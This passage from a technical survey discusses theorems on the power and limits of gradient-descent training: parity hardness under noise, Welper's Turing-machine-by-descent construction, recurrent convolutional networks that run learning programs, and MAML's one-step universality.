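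With a billion weights, a million steps, a learning rate of 0.01, A = 1 and σ = 10⁻⁶, the factor in front of the last bracket is about 3 × 10¹⁴. For parities on 200 bits and exact averages, the upper bound on accuracy is then 0.78. A sharper version for parities replaces the fourth root with a square root, which limits the advantage over guessing to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Theorem 4 uses this sharper version. It covers networks of polynomial size trained on exact averages with fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, a learning rate and derivative range of at most 2^(n/10), and a noise variance of at least 2^(−n/10). For large enough n, such training can't learn parities with an accuracy of 1/2 + 2^(−n/10). The exponents show the proof's margin. The steps, learning rate and derivative range contribute a factor of at most 2^(0.3n), and dividing by σ contributes at most 2^(0.05n). The square root of the cross-predictability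 is 2^(−0.5n), so the product is at most 2^(−0.15n) times the square root of the number of weights.

For n = 1,000, the theorem rules out success within 10³⁰ steps, even if the gradient noise has a standard deviation of only 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. If noise this small were in the labels instead, a learner could round them back to 1 or −1 and use Gaussian elimination, so the failure comes from the way training uses the data.

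*Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018), an earlier version of this work, illustrated the difficulty with images of a 13 × 13 grid whose squares were each black with probability 1/2. The label was the parity of the number of black squares. A ReLU network with three hidden layers fitted 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. The experiment used SGD with random starting weights and no added noise, so it doesn't test the theorem directly. Random starting weights also create a separate obstacle. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, with such weights, the gradient for even one fixed parity is exponentially small in the number of positions.

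### Removing the assumptions

Abbe and Sandon argue that the theorem needs each of its limits. Without a given limit, training could learn the target as follows:

| Limit removed | How training could then succeed |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | The designer includes a section of the network for every possible target |
| Number of steps | The weights wander until they happen to match the target |
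| Learning rate | A huge rate makes up for the tiny difference between the gradients |
| Range of derivatives | The designer makes the output extremely sensitive to certain weights, which has the same effect as a huge learning rate |
| Noise | The designer starts some weights at a local maximum of the loss, where a tiny push grows |

The noise matters most for simulation. Exact averages contain information about the target, and a network could amplify it. If a deviation doubles at every step, one that starts at 2⁻⁵⁰ reaches about 1 after 50 steps. With noise, the random part of the deviation grows at the same rate and starts far larger than the useful part. Low cross-predictability is also necessary, since otherwise the class could consist of a single easy function.

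The 1/m term, where m is the batch size, arises because two unrelated functions agree by chance on somewhat more or less than half of a finite batch. Their squared correlation on m examples averages about 1/m. In the example with a billion weights, the batch would need about 10⁶⁶ examples to bring the possible advantage down to 0.01. The rounding theorem of Abbe and colleagues needs only about 5 × 10¹⁵ at a precision of 10⁻⁶, even though it allows worst-case rounding. The Gaussian bound is therefore informative for exact averages but almost uninformative for batches of a realistic size.

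With one example per batch, the bound is vacuous because two functions either agree or disagree on a single example, and their squared correlation is 1 in both cases.

With n = 4,000, noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, is enough for Theorem 4. When a network with the noise-tolerant gadget trains on exact averages, the gradients from the true labels and from coin flips typically differ by at most 10⁻⁶⁰² of their size, so the noise hides the difference. When it trains on single examples, the label decides whether a weight moves to 0.5 or −0.5. The noise is too small to change that, and it stays within the gadget's tolerance even over a trillion steps.

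### Too few weights per step

Single-example SGD has its own limits, one of which applies when each step changes only a few weights, as in coordinate descent.

Suppose a learner sees one labelled example, records r bits about it and forgets the example. Abbe and Sandon prove that these bits carry almost no information about a random parity unless r is a sizeable fraction of n. For r = 10 and n = 100, the joint distribution of the bits and the hidden subset differs from independence by at most about one part in a million. An update to a few weights is also a short record, because a list of the changed weights and their new values describes it.

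Theorem 5 extends this to a whole training run. If each weight has on the order of log n bits and the number of weights updated per step grows more slowly than n/log n, SGD can't learn parities within 2^(n/24) steps. For n = 1,000, the proof covers records of up to 41 bits per example and about 3.5 trillion examples. In a network with a million 16-bit weights, recording one update takes 36 bits, 20 to identify the weight and 16 for its new value, so the proof covers only one updated weight per step.

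The total size of the memory doesn't matter here. The learner may keep and consult every record it has made. Raz's theorem, which Abbe and Sandon cite for the size of their parity network, instead applies to a learner whose total memory is limited but can be rewritten freely. A simulation needs enough memory overall and must be able to rewrite enough of it at each step. Abbe and Sandon's parity learner meets the second requirement by changing on the order of n weights per step.

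### More noise, or smaller steps

Noise can reduce ordinary SGD to the same situation. Let D be the largest update that any weight receives, and add uniform noise between −D·|E| and D·|E| to each of the |E| weights. Unless a weight's total change falls near the edge of this range, every possible update was equally likely to produce it, so it carries no information about the example. The chance of landing near the edge is at most 1/|E| per weight, so on average at most one weight per step carries any information. This requires noise up to |E| times as large as the largest update. Abbe and Sandon call this amount ridiculously large at first glance, but point out that much of it cancels over a long run with a low learning rate.

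Theorem 6 needs much less gradient noise because it also adds noise to the starting weights. The possible weights then have a smooth probability distribution, which a training step on one example shifts and slightly distorts. Averaged over all examples, the resulting distributions are almost the same for parity labels as for coin flips. A little fresh noise at each step keeps the distribution smooth enough to repeat the argument. Someone who saw every update might still work out the parity, but not from the final weights alone.

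Suppose a network has M weights and the first three derivatives of its loss stay below B. After T steps at learning rate γ, its accuracy exceeds 1/2 by at most the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to T·M⁴·B²·γ²/n, and the second is tiny for large n unless T is exponentially large. If the derivatives exceed B with some probability p, the bound rises by 2p. Halving the learning rate usually doubles the number of steps a network needs. If T is 1/γ, the first term is proportional to γ, so it goes to zero as the learning rate does. The noise per update is proportional to γ^(3/2), so it shrinks faster than the updates themselves and, for small γ, is much smaller than the signal it hides.

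The theorem doesn't rule out the noise-tolerant network, because that network's learning rate doesn't fall as n grows and each write moves a weight much further than the noise does. What the theorem does rule out is simulation by many tiny steps on a smooth, blurred network. This result is far from practice, since with a million weights, n = 100 and B = 1, the main term is small only if the learning rate is far below 10⁻²², which corresponds to more than 10²² steps.

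The size of the steps also matters in more ordinary learning problems. In *From Information to Generative Exponent*, Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025) studied targets that depend on a single hidden direction in d-dimensional Gaussian data. If the label is z³ − 3z, where z is the input's coordinate along that direction, SGD that uses each example once needs on the order of d² examples. Taking two steps on the same example can reduce this to roughly d. The first step puts the label into the weights, so the second gradient contains powers of the label, which can reveal the direction with fewer examples. The first step must be large enough for this to work, and as its learning rate falls, the number of examples needed rises back to d².

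### Limits without added noise

The theorems about noisy averages apply to a modified form of training. Barzilai and Shamir prove limits for plain single-example SGD, without adding noise or relying on statistical queries.

One result concerns a two-layer network trained to learn sin(u·x), where x is a Gaussian input with d coordinates and u is an unknown vector of length √d. Such functions are a continuous counterpart of parities. The network starts with random weights, its learning rate is at most 1/d, and its loss falls as its output correlates better with the label. With high probability, the loss stays exponentially close to its starting value for exp(d^(1/3)) steps. This holds even if the activation function is a sine, in which case a single unit could represent the target exactly. The guarantee is weak in moderate dimensions because exp(d^(1/3)) is only about 22,000 for d = 1,000,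 though it reaches about 3 × 10⁴³ for d = 1,000,000.

This happens because the average loss is nearly flat. The gradient on each example is large, but almost all of it is unrelated to u, so the weights move roughly like a random walk. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and u is about 1/√d, and SGD doesn't noticeably increase it. Abbe and Sandon's network avoids this because its starting weights make it store each example instead of drifting towards the target.

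Barzilai and Shamir's general theorem does not cover the networks that Abbe, Sandon and their colleagues designed. It requires that the largest possible squared gradient at the first layer's outputs, divided by the average squared gradient in the direction where that average is smallest, not grow quickly with d. In the designed networks, some gradients vanish once a value is in memory, so this ratio becomes infinite. The random walk argument then fails because the gradients no longer keep pushing the weights randomly in every direction. Barzilai and Shamir bound the ratio for two-layer networks with standard activation functions, but they leave open whether only artificial constructions make it large in deeper networks.

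## Stepping through a Turing machine with a hand-made loss

In the networks of Abbe, Sandon and their colleagues, a protected circuit computes each step of the program, and the gradient only stores the result. In *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (2020; published in *Neural Networks* in 2022), G. Welper instead designs the loss so that the best downhill direction always leads from a Turing machine's present state to its next one, and each descent step carries out one step of the machine.

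Welper asks whether a designer can always rebuild a network that trains badly so that it trains well. Welper's theorem is that if some algorithm can find good weights for the original network from the training inputs and labels, then a larger network containing the original one reaches the same weights through training. A hard problem stays hard, because if the algorithm is an exhaustive search that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, training also takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Welper offers the result as orientation for meta-learning, the study of how to learn learning methods, not as a practical design.

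### The extended network

The extended network has two branches, the original network and a subnetwork that acts as the Turing machine. Two switches control which part of the network reaches the output. Training minimises half the squared error over one fixed training set. The network takes all the training inputs at once because the Turing machine has to read them from its tape.

The machine also needs the labels, and the first descent step copies them into a list of weights z. Suppose there are two training examples, with labels 3 and 4. At the start z is (0, 0), and one switch passes z straight to the output. The error is (−3, −4), so a step with learning rate 1 changes z to (3, 4).

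This switch responds to the size of z. Once the squares of its entries add up to more than a small threshold, the switch disconnects z from the output and connects the rest of the network. The Turing machine can still read z, but only through a stop-gradient, so training never changes the copied labels. (The method fails if all the labels are close to zero, because the switch then doesn't flip.)

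The other switch chooses between the two branches. While the machine runs, its branch produces a large output, which the switch passes on, so all gradients go to the machine's weights. When the machine halts, the branch's output becomes small, and the switch instead passes on the output of the original network, which takes its weights from the machine's output tape. The extension adds at most 12 layers, not counting any layers that convert numbers to bits and back.

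### Replacing the squared error with another loss

The Turing machine needs its own loss, ℓ, but training minimises the squared error. Welper reconciles the two by making the machine's branch output a vector of length √(2ℓ) that is perpendicular to the vector of labels.

For the labels (3, 4), a perpendicular list of length 1 is (0.8, −0.6). If ℓ is 2, the branch outputs twice this list, (1.6, −1.2). The errors are −1.4 and −5.2, and half the sum of their squares is 14.5. This equals ℓ plus 12.5, which is half the sum of the squared labels. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared-error loss always equals ℓ plus this constant, so it has the same gradient as ℓ.

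While the machine runs, the network therefore does worse on its task than one that outputs zero for every example. The loss rises from 12.5 to 12.5 + ℓ when the labels have been copied. All the improvement comes at the end, when the original network appears with its computed weights.

### Machine states as corners

Welper gives two versions of ℓ. In the version whose loss falls at every step of the machine, each complete state, including the tape contents and head positions, has its own weight. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1, so the possible lists of weights form a simplex, which is a triangle for three states and a tetrahedron for four. At each corner, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, which means that the machine is in the corresponding state.

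Take a machine that goes from A to B to C and then halts. The designer fixes the loss at the corners and at the midpoints of the edges:

| Point | Loss |
|---|---|
| Corner A | 3 |
| Corner B | 2 |
| Corner C | 1 |
| Midpoint of A and B | 2.5 |
| Midpoint of B and C | 1.5 |
| Midpoint of A and C | 4 |

ReLU units can fill in the rest, so that the loss is linear in the region between each corner and the two nearest midpoints.

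The weights have to stay inside the triangle, so they can't follow ordinary gradient descent. Near A, the loss is 3 − b + 2c, where b and c are the weights for B and C. An ordinary step from A with learning rate 1 would change b to 1 and c to −2, which is far outside the triangle. Welper instead uses the Frank-Wolfe method, or conditional gradient method. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (Braun, Carderera and colleagues, 2022) describes its basic step, which approximates the loss near the current point by a linear function, finds the corner of the permitted region where that function is lowest, and moves towards that corner.

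In the example, the method compares these slopes, measured as the change in loss per full length of an edge:

| Current corner | Towards A | Towards B | Towards C | Next corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (stay) | −1 | 2 | B |
| B | 1 | 0 (stay) | −1 | C |
| C | 6 | 1 | 0 (stay) | C |

Each time, the weights move all the way to the chosen corner. With the labels 3 and 4, the training loss is 15.5 at A and 14.5 at B. At C the machine has halted, and the loss drops to that of the original network with the computed weights.

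Each step must move the weights all the way to the next corner. According to Braun and colleagues, a popular rule moves a fraction 2/(t + 2) of the way at step t, counting from 0. The weights would then reach B in the first step, but the second would take them only two thirds of the way from B to C, leaving them between two states. Line search, which stops at the lowest point along the edge, works in this version because that point is the next corner.

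### The cost of a loss that always falls

The designer chooses the corner values by running the Turing machine from every possible state and counting the steps until it halts. The more steps remain, the higher the loss. A state from which the machine never halts gets the highest value.

With |Q| control states (the entries in the machine's finite list of states) and d tapes of τ cells that each hold one of two symbols, the number of corners is about

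|Q| · 2^(dτ) · τ^d.

The middle factor counts the possible tape contents, and the last one counts the possible head positions. For 10 control states and two tapes of 10 cells, this comes to about 1.05 billion extra weights, plus one for each label. With 20 cells per tape, the count rises to 4.4 × 10¹⁵. The loss formula also has a term for every pair of corners, and even with 10 cells per tape there are about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ pairs.

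The loss is in effect a lookup table. Welper concedes that the designer has to know all the relevant computations beforehand and hard-code them into the loss. In the example, the designer has to set a high value halfway between A and C so that training doesn't skip the computation. If that midpoint were 2, the average of the two corners, the slope from A to C would be −2, and training would jump straight to the final state.

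This version therefore breaks the condition that the designer may not do the difficult computation in advance. It proves that a network exists, but anyone who could build that network could read the answer from its loss values without training it.

### Keeping the tapes in separate weights

The other version is far smaller. The corners now represent only the control state and the symbols under the heads, so there are 2^d · |Q| of them. Each tape cell has a weight of its own, which is 1 or −1, and a marker, which is 1 if the head is there and 0 otherwise. The total is about

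2^d · |Q| + 2dτ,

again plus one weight per label. For 10 control states and two tapes of 10 cells, it is 40 + 40 = 80, and doubling the length of the tapes raises it only to 120.

The loss gains three squared terms, which write a symbol, move the head and read the next symbol. Stop-gradients make sure that each term changes only the weights it should. Suppose a tape holds (1, −1, 1), the markers are (0, 1, 0), and the machine's rule is to write 1 and move right. These things happen in a single update:

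- The writing term is ½(−1 − 1)², half the squared difference between the old symbol and the new one. Its derivative with respect to the second cell is −2, so a step with learning rate 1 changes that cell from −1 to 1. The other cells have markers of 0 and don't change.
- The moving term is half the squared distance between the present markers and the shifted ones. One step turns (0, 1, 0) into (0, 0, 1).
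- The reading term favours corners whose symbol matches the third cell. The control-state weights therefore jump to the corner for the new control state and the symbol 1.

The jump must reach both the correct control state and the correct symbol, so the designer gives the preferences different sizes. For a large number b, the preference is on the order of b³ for the correct control state and b² for the correct symbol. When the next cell holds the same symbol as the present one, the reading term has no gradient, so a preference of size b for keeping the present symbol determines the choice.

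The loss can no longer fall at every step. A machine may return to the same control state and symbol many times with different tapes, and one corner can't have a different loss each time. All the corners before halting therefore have the same value in the part of the loss that guides the control state. Between each corner and its successor, the designer puts a valley that is deepest a quarter of the way along. The slope into the valley points towards the successor, and a move of fixed length carries the weights across the valley. Line search would fail because it would stop at the bottom.

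From the successor, the way back also leads downhill, but only half as steeply as the way forward, so the machine moves forward. This works only if no two corners lead directly to each other. A machine that scans a tape without changing its control state breaks this condition whenever it reads a 1 after a 0 or a 0 after a 1. Welper fixes this by making three copies of each control state and using them in rotation. The example then has 160 weights in total.

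The loss drops below its normal range when the machine halts. With two tapes, the smallest whole number b that satisfies all the conditions is 17. For this b, up to a common scale factor, the loss stays between a constant c and c + 4,630 while the machine runs, and is at most c − 283 when it halts. The switch triggers when the loss falls below a threshold set between c − 283 and c.

Welper assumes exact arithmetic, and the two kinds of weights would probably respond differently to noise. A Frank-Wolfe step only compares slopes, so in the three-state example an error of up to 0.5 in each slope wouldn't change which corner is chosen, and the weights would still land exactly on it. The tape cells and markers follow ordinary gradients, so their errors could build up over a long run.

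### Whether a falling loss has to be expensive

Older work on Hopfield networks suggests that computing with a loss that always falls does not inherently require a large number of weights, despite the contrast between 1.05 billion weights and 80. In these networks, any two connected units influence each other with equal weight. As the units update one after another, a quantity called the energy never rises.

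Orponen (1996), in *The Computational Power of Discrete Hopfield Nets with Hidden Units*, proved that despite this restriction, networks of polynomial size can compute everything that a Turing machine can compute with polynomial memory, even if the machine also receives extra information for each input length. Síma and Orponen (2003), in *Continuous-Time Symmetric Hopfield Nets Are Computationally Universal*, extended the simulation to networks that change smoothly over time, which brings them closer to gradient descent with tiny steps. Such a network needs only 18n + 7 units to reproduce any computation that settles down in an ordinary recurrent network of n on/off units.

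The networks' computing power depends on large connection weights. Orponen also showed that if the weights grow only polynomially, the networks can compute no more than a polynomial-time machine with the same kind of extra information. When the weights are whole numbers, every change of a unit lowers the energy by at least a fixed amount, so a small range of energies allows only a few changes.

A designer might use this in training by adding a binary step counter and letting the loss fall as the count rises. Counting to a million takes 20 bits, though the highest bit must lower the loss 524,288 times as much as the lowest. Nobody would need to know in advance how long each computation takes. But this idea would need its own proof, because a Hopfield network changes its units while its connection weights stay fixed, and it has no squared error on labels. The huge size of the falling-loss version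 may come from the way it stores the machine's state rather than from the falling loss itself.

### Whether this is still gradient descent

The method differs from ordinary training in several ways:

| Aspect | What the construction uses |
|---|---|
| Update rule | Frank-Wolfe steps for the corner weights, ordinary gradient steps for the rest |
| Learning rates | Separate values for the copied labels, the tapes and the head markers |
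| Gradients | Stop-gradients at chosen connections |
| Units | Products, divisions and square roots as well as ReLU |
| End of training | A rule that stops training once the loss is below a set threshold |

Some of these are minor. Transformers already multiply activations together, and their normalisation layers divide by a square root. Large training runs also mix update rules. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training most parts of a language model with the optimiser Muon and other parts, including the embeddings and the prediction layer, with AdamW.

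The Frank-Wolfe method is closer to current practice than it looks. Sfyraki and Wang (2025) proved in *Lions and Muons* that Muon with weight decay is exactly a Frank-Wolfe method that uses randomly sampled examples. The same is true of Lion, an optimiser found by an automated search over programs. Lion's permitted region is a box in which every weight lies between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. At each step, Lion moves the weights towards a corner of that box.

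However, it moves them only a small fraction of the way, equal to the learning rate times λ. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is one part in 100,000. Welper's corner weights move the whole way, so they keep nothing of their previous values. Lion and Muon also use momentum, which would mix earlier moves into the present one. Sfyraki and Wang's result therefore makes it reasonable to count Frank-Wolfe steps as training, but it doesn't show that Lion or Muon could run this construction.

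The stopping rule is needed because a Frank-Wolfe step could change the machine's weights after it halts. No gradient reaches the weights at that point, so an ordinary gradient step would leave them unchanged, but in a Frank-Wolfe step all corners are equally good, and the method could pick any of them. The same tie occurs in the first step, which copies the labels. The proof relies on this step leaving the machine's state unchanged, which requires a rule that the weights stay the same when there is a tie.

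Stop-gradients are the most serious departure because they make universality almost automatic. With them, one step can replace a weight with whatever next value the network computes, as in the state machine from Redwood Research, and that value can encode the next state of a Turing machine. The head markers in the 80-weight version already move this way. It is therefore unsurprising that a small network with free use of stop-gradients can run a program during training, but the 80-weight version still shows that ordinary squared error on real labels is enough to drive the program.

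The falling-loss version's hand-made loss contains no stop-gradients, so the slopes that guide the machine are real slopes of the loss. That makes this version the better example of computing by descent, but it needs a table of answers worked out in advance. The later full-batch construction of Abbe and colleagues uses plain gradient descent for every weight, which neither version here does.

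## One small architecture for every short learning program

Abbe and Sandon's universality theorem requires the designer to choose the learning algorithm before training starts. A single network that worked for all algorithms would remove this requirement.

### Searching over short programs

Abbe and Sandon come close to this by building in an algorithm that searches through other algorithms. For inputs of n bits and a chosen constant c, the search has four steps:

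1. List every program of at most log log n bits.
2. Train all of them in parallel on the same nᶜ examples, and interrupt any program that spends more than nᶜ steps on one example.
3. Test them all on nᶜ fresh examples.
4. Keep the predictor that got the most labels right.

This search is itself an efficient learning algorithm, so single-example SGD can run it on a network of polynomial size. The designer needs to know only an upper bound on how many examples and how much time a suitable program would need.

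The limit on program length keeps the list short. With logarithms to base 2, inputs of 65,536 bits allow programs of up to 4 bits, and there are at most 31 of those. The test is reliable with so few candidates. For example, 10,000 test examples are enough to measure a program's accuracy to within about one percentage point.

A program for Gaussian elimination has the same length whatever n is, so the limit exceeds that length once n is large enough. However, a 100-bit program is included only when n reaches 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, a number with about 4 × 10²⁹ digits. A limit of log n bits would also keep the number of programs polynomial, at about 2n, and would include 100-bit programs once n reached about 10³⁰. With either limit, the guarantee applies to inputs far longer than any real ones.

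A refined version of the search needs a bound only on each program's memory and time per prediction, not on the number of examples. It finds the program that does best after one training example, then after two, four, eight and so on. Its accuracy therefore stays close to the best any listed program could reach with a quarter of the examples.

The designer of this version can't say in advance when learning should end, so the network mixes learning with prediction. Its memory changes only when its output is wrong, which makes errors easy to count. When the error count reaches a perfect square, the network tries to store the next example, and otherwise it makes its best prediction. Storing 1,000 examples takes about a million errors, but the share of steps spent on learning keeps shrinking.

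The noise-tolerant network can also run the basic search. Abbe and Sandon see no easy way to add the refinement to it, because its write-once memory has a fixed size.

### Why no network can learn everything

Abbe and colleagues warn that their simulation theorem does not mean that a single network can learn anything that some algorithm can learn. For every efficiently computable function, there is a trivial learner that ignores the data and outputs that function. A network that matched every learner would match these too, so it could learn every efficiently computable function. This is impossible if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist, as most of cryptography assumes.

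Cryptographers can use a one-way function to build a family of functions with secret keys. Anyone who has the key can quickly compute the function's outputs, which serve as labels, but without it, no polynomial-time method can distinguish them from coin flips. A network that learned to predict these labels better than chance would break the cryptography.

This doesn't contradict the search over short programs, because a trivial learner for a keyed function has to contain the key. If the key has n bits, almost all of these learners need programs of about n bits, but the search only covers programs of up to log log n bits. With n = 65,536, that is at most 31 programs for 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ keys. Longer inputs don't help, because the key grows much faster than the limit. Gaussian elimination avoids this problem because one fixed program finds the hidden subset from the data. A single network design can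 therefore match each fixed program once the inputs are long enough, but it can't learn every function on inputs of a given length.

### A network that repeats one small filter

In *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms*, Goel, Kakade and colleagues (2022) object that the designer of Abbe and Sandon's networks builds in the learning algorithm as a circuit, so the networks do not discover it. The designer also builds in the search over programs this way. Random starting weights would not produce such a circuit, because its size grows with the algorithm's running time and the chance of drawing it shrinks exponentially with its size.

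A Turing machine's table of rules stays the same size however long the machine runs, and each step affects only the cell under the head and perhaps one neighbour. Goel and colleagues therefore encode the table in a filter, a small network that reads a 3 × 3 patch of a grid and computes a new value for the centre cell. The full network applies this filter at every position, then again to the resulting grid, always with the same weights.

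Suppose there are m training examples with d bits each. An input then passes through four parts:

- The memory layer is a table of weights with m + 1 rows and d + 1 columns. Each column is multiplied by one input bit, except the last, which is multiplied by 1.
- Extra columns filled with 1s extend the table to the right and provide working space.
- The filter, which has five layers of weights and uses ReLU units, updates the whole grid L times. L is proportional to t + m + d, where t is the machine's running time.
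- A two-layer network reads each cell of the original table, and the sum of its outputs is the prediction.

For 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, the memory layer has 101,101 weights. The filter has on the order of 10,000·s² weights for a machine with s states, and this number doesn't depend on the data or the running time.

### SGD stores the examples

All the weights in the memory layer start at zero, and SGD fills one row per example. Inputs and labels consist of 1s and −1s. With two examples of two bits each, the rows are:

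| Step | Input | Label | Row after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 1 | (1/3, −1/3, 1/3) |
| 2 | (−1, −1) | −1 | (1/3, 1/3, −1/3) |
| 3 (dummy example) | (1, 1) | 1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |

Each row holds y·x/3, where x is the input and y the label, followed by y/3. The sign of the last entry gives the label, and multiplying the signs of the other entries by the label recovers the input.

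The network outputs 0 throughout this phase, so the label y alone determines the error. The derivative of the output with respect to a weight in the current row is 18 times the matching input bit x. With a learning rate of 1/54, each step changes the weight by y · 18 · x/54 = y·x/3.

The filter also makes sure only one row changes. It identifies the first empty row by detecting cells that hold 0 and lie directly below a filled cell or the top edge. It sets those cells to −1/9, and each application of the filter spreads this value one row up and down until it fills the table. The final two layers turn −1/9 into 0, which keeps the output at zero.

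The gradient still has to reach only the current row, so Goel and colleagues need a filter with a chosen value and slope at each input. This is possible because only finitely many inputs occur. Around each one, a few ReLU units can form a small bump that passes through the required value, with a slope of 1 in the row that SGD should write and 0 elsewhere.

### The forward pass runs the program

Suppose the input (−1, 1) now arrives for prediction. After multiplication by the input bits, the grid contains:

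| Row | Contents |
|---|---|
| First example | (−1/3, −1/3, 1/3) |
| Second example | (−1/3, 1/3, −1/3) |
| Dummy example | (−1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |

Because the dummy example is all 1s, the bottom row now holds the new input. The Turing machine has everything it needs on its tape and can undo the multiplication to recover the training examples.

When the bottom row is full, the filter places the machine's head in the row's last cell, next to the working space. From then on, each application of the filter carries out one step of the machine. Each cell holds one number whose base-3 digits record the tape symbol, the current phase, whether the head is there and, if so, the machine's state. A signal that the computing phase has begun spreads through the grid just ahead of the head. The machine finally writes its prediction in the top left cell, and the last two layers convert the prediction to 1 or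 −1 and set every other cell to 0.

The whole learning algorithm therefore runs again for every prediction. If it takes a million steps, each prediction needs at least a million applications of the filter. With 1,000 stored examples, the grid has about a billion cells, so one prediction requires about 10¹⁵ evaluations of the same small network.

### Random restarts find the program

The designer does not set the filter's weights. Instead, each weight starts at a random value from a finite set that depends only on s. The main theorem of Goel and colleagues compares the result with any learner that a Turing machine with at most s states can run in t steps on m examples. With probability at least

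s^(−c·s²),

where c is a constant, one training run produces a predictor whose error is no higher than that learner's. This holds for every distribution of labelled data.

The number of weights is proportional to s², and each weight has a number of possible values proportional to s, so the chance of drawing one particular setting is about 1 in s^(c·s²). For a fixed s, the chance of success stays the same as the size of the inputs, the number of examples and the running time grow.

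One run will almost certainly fail, so the procedure repeats training with new random filters and keeps the predictor that does best on a separate validation set. To keep the probability of failure below δ, it needs about s^(c·s²)·ln(1/δ) restarts. The corollary in the main text has an exponent proportional to s, an error left over from the original submission. The appendix uses s², and a footnote there explains that the original submission had undercounted the filter's weights.

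Even for a small machine with s = 10, there are about a million weights with 3,845 possible values each, so the guaranteed chance of success is around 1 in 10³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The validation set grows only with the logarithm of the number of restarts, so about 165 billion examples would be enough to choose among all the resulting predictors with a loss of at most one percentage point.

Goel and colleagues compare their result with a well-known argument in the tradition of Leonid Levin's universal search. One could list all Turing machines up to some size, run each on the training data and keep the one that does best on validation data. This would take far less computation than the neural version. With three tape symbols and five possible moves, there are only about 10⁶⁵ rule tables for ten states. The neural version needs many more attempts because it must get a million separate weights right. Many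 other weight settings probably compute the same function, so the true chance of success should be better than the bound, but the researchers concede that their constants are far too large for practice.

A further procedure removes the need to choose s in advance. Given M additional examples, it tries every machine size up to the tenth root of M and keeps the best predictor. With enough examples, that predictor matches any fixed machine, and the procedure can learn every class of functions that some efficient algorithm can learn. The cryptographic limit still holds, because a machine of fixed size can't contain a key that grows with the input.

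### The filter's learning rate is zero

Goel and colleagues set the learning rate to zero for all the shared weights, so SGD trains only the memory layer and never changes the filter. They find the program by random drawing and validation, and use SGD only to supply its data.

The construction depends on this exemption because the gradient has to pass through the filter to reach the memory layer. At any other learning rate, the step that stores an example would also alter the program. Abbe and Sandon solve a stricter form of the problem by training every weight, and they use flat regions to protect their circuit. Goel and colleagues solve a looser form, but they can use ordinary ReLU units and don't have to build in a program.

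They suggest that a better choice of learning rate might work in practice, and they list using SGD for more than memorising as an obvious improvement. Ordinary training can find useful filters for some tasks. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about work at the research organisation FAR AI, describes a network that also repeats one convolutional block. The author trained it on 9 × 9 mazes and then applied it to a 33 × 33 maze. Filling dead ends needs only a local rule: an open cell other than the start or exit becomes a wall if three of its four neighbours are walls. Repeating this rule eventually leaves only the path. This is evidence that gradient descent can find a simple repeated program, but it gives no guarantee for programs in general.

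Validation may also select a program that suits only one problem. If the data come from one parity function, the best program might have the hidden subset built in instead of a method for finding it. Goel and colleagues propose testing each filter on several learning problems and keeping the one with the best average result. A program with a single answer built in would then do badly, and the search would not have to start again for each new problem.

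### One gradient step on a deep network

An earlier theorem needs only one update. In *Meta-Learning and Universality*, Finn and Levine (2017) studied MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which trains a network on many tasks to find starting weights from which it can learn a new task in one or a few gradient steps. They asked whether using plain gradient descent limits what MAML can learn, compared with a recurrent network that reads the whole training set as input.

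For a single training example, they proved that it doesn't. For any continuous rule that produces a prediction from a training input x, its label y and a new input x*, there is a deep ReLU network that approximates the rule as closely as desired after one gradient step on (x, y).

A simplified version shows how the step stores the example. Let φ(x) be a list with a 1 in the position that stands for x and 0s elsewhere, and let W be a table of weights that starts at zero. If e(y) is the error signal that reaches W, one step with learning rate α changes W to

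−α · e(y) · φ(x)ᵀ.

This writes the error signal, which contains the label, into the column for x. A new input x* then selects its own column. If x* equals x, the network receives the stored label, and otherwise it receives zeros. That is enough to remember one example but not to follow an arbitrary rule. If the stored input was 3 and the new one is 5, the network can't recover the 3 from the zeros it receives.

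Finn and Levine therefore place N tables in a row. One gradient step changes all of them, and if α is small, their product changes by a sum of N terms. Each term compares x with x* in a different way:

−α · Σ Aᵢ · e(y) · φ(x)ᵀ · BᵢᵀBᵢ · φ(x*).

The designer chooses the matrices Aᵢ and Bᵢ by setting the starting weights. With enough terms, the sum contains all the information about x, y and x*, and later layers can compute the prediction from it.

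Before the update, these final layers must send back a gradient that contains the label, and after it they must compute the answer. Part of the signal they receive is zero before the update and non-zero after it, which switches them from the first task to the second.

The proof requires a non-zero learning rate and a loss whose gradient preserves the label. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, both qualify. The result extends to a single step averaged over several examples, as long as the rule doesn't depend on their order. *Meta Learning Is All You Need*, a set of slides, adds that the theorem assumes distinct training examples.

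This universality is weaker than it may seem. The proof ignores rounding, which can destroy the information in an averaged gradient. It also doesn't limit the size of the network. A learning algorithm that needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps counts as a function like any other, and the final layers may need exponentially many units to approximate it. The theorems of Abbe and Sandon and of Goel and colleagues, by contrast, keep the network's size and the number of steps polynomial.

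MAML has the practical advantage of finding its starting weights by training. In Finn and Levine's experiments, networks that started from these weights resisted overfitting on tiny data sets, even after many more gradient steps than MAML had trained them for. They also performed better than recurrent networks on unfamiliar tasks. However, the theorem shows only that suitable starting weights exist, not that training on many tasks would find them.

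### Where the computation happens

The three constructions use gradient descent to very different degrees:

| Construction | Source of the program | Work of the gradient steps | Work of the forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbe and Sandon, with the smallest circuit | The designer builds it in | Store the tape after each machine step | Computes one machine step |
| Goel and colleagues | Random draws and validation | Store the training examples | Runs the whole learning program |
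| Finn and Levine | The starting weights | Store the examples in one step | Computes the whole learning rule |

Suppose a learning program reads 1,000 examples and runs for a million steps. Abbe and Sandon's network needs about two million weight updates. The network of Goel and colleagues needs 1,001 updates, after which its weights never change. Finn and Levine's network needs a single update, but it must be large enough to compute the final prediction at once.

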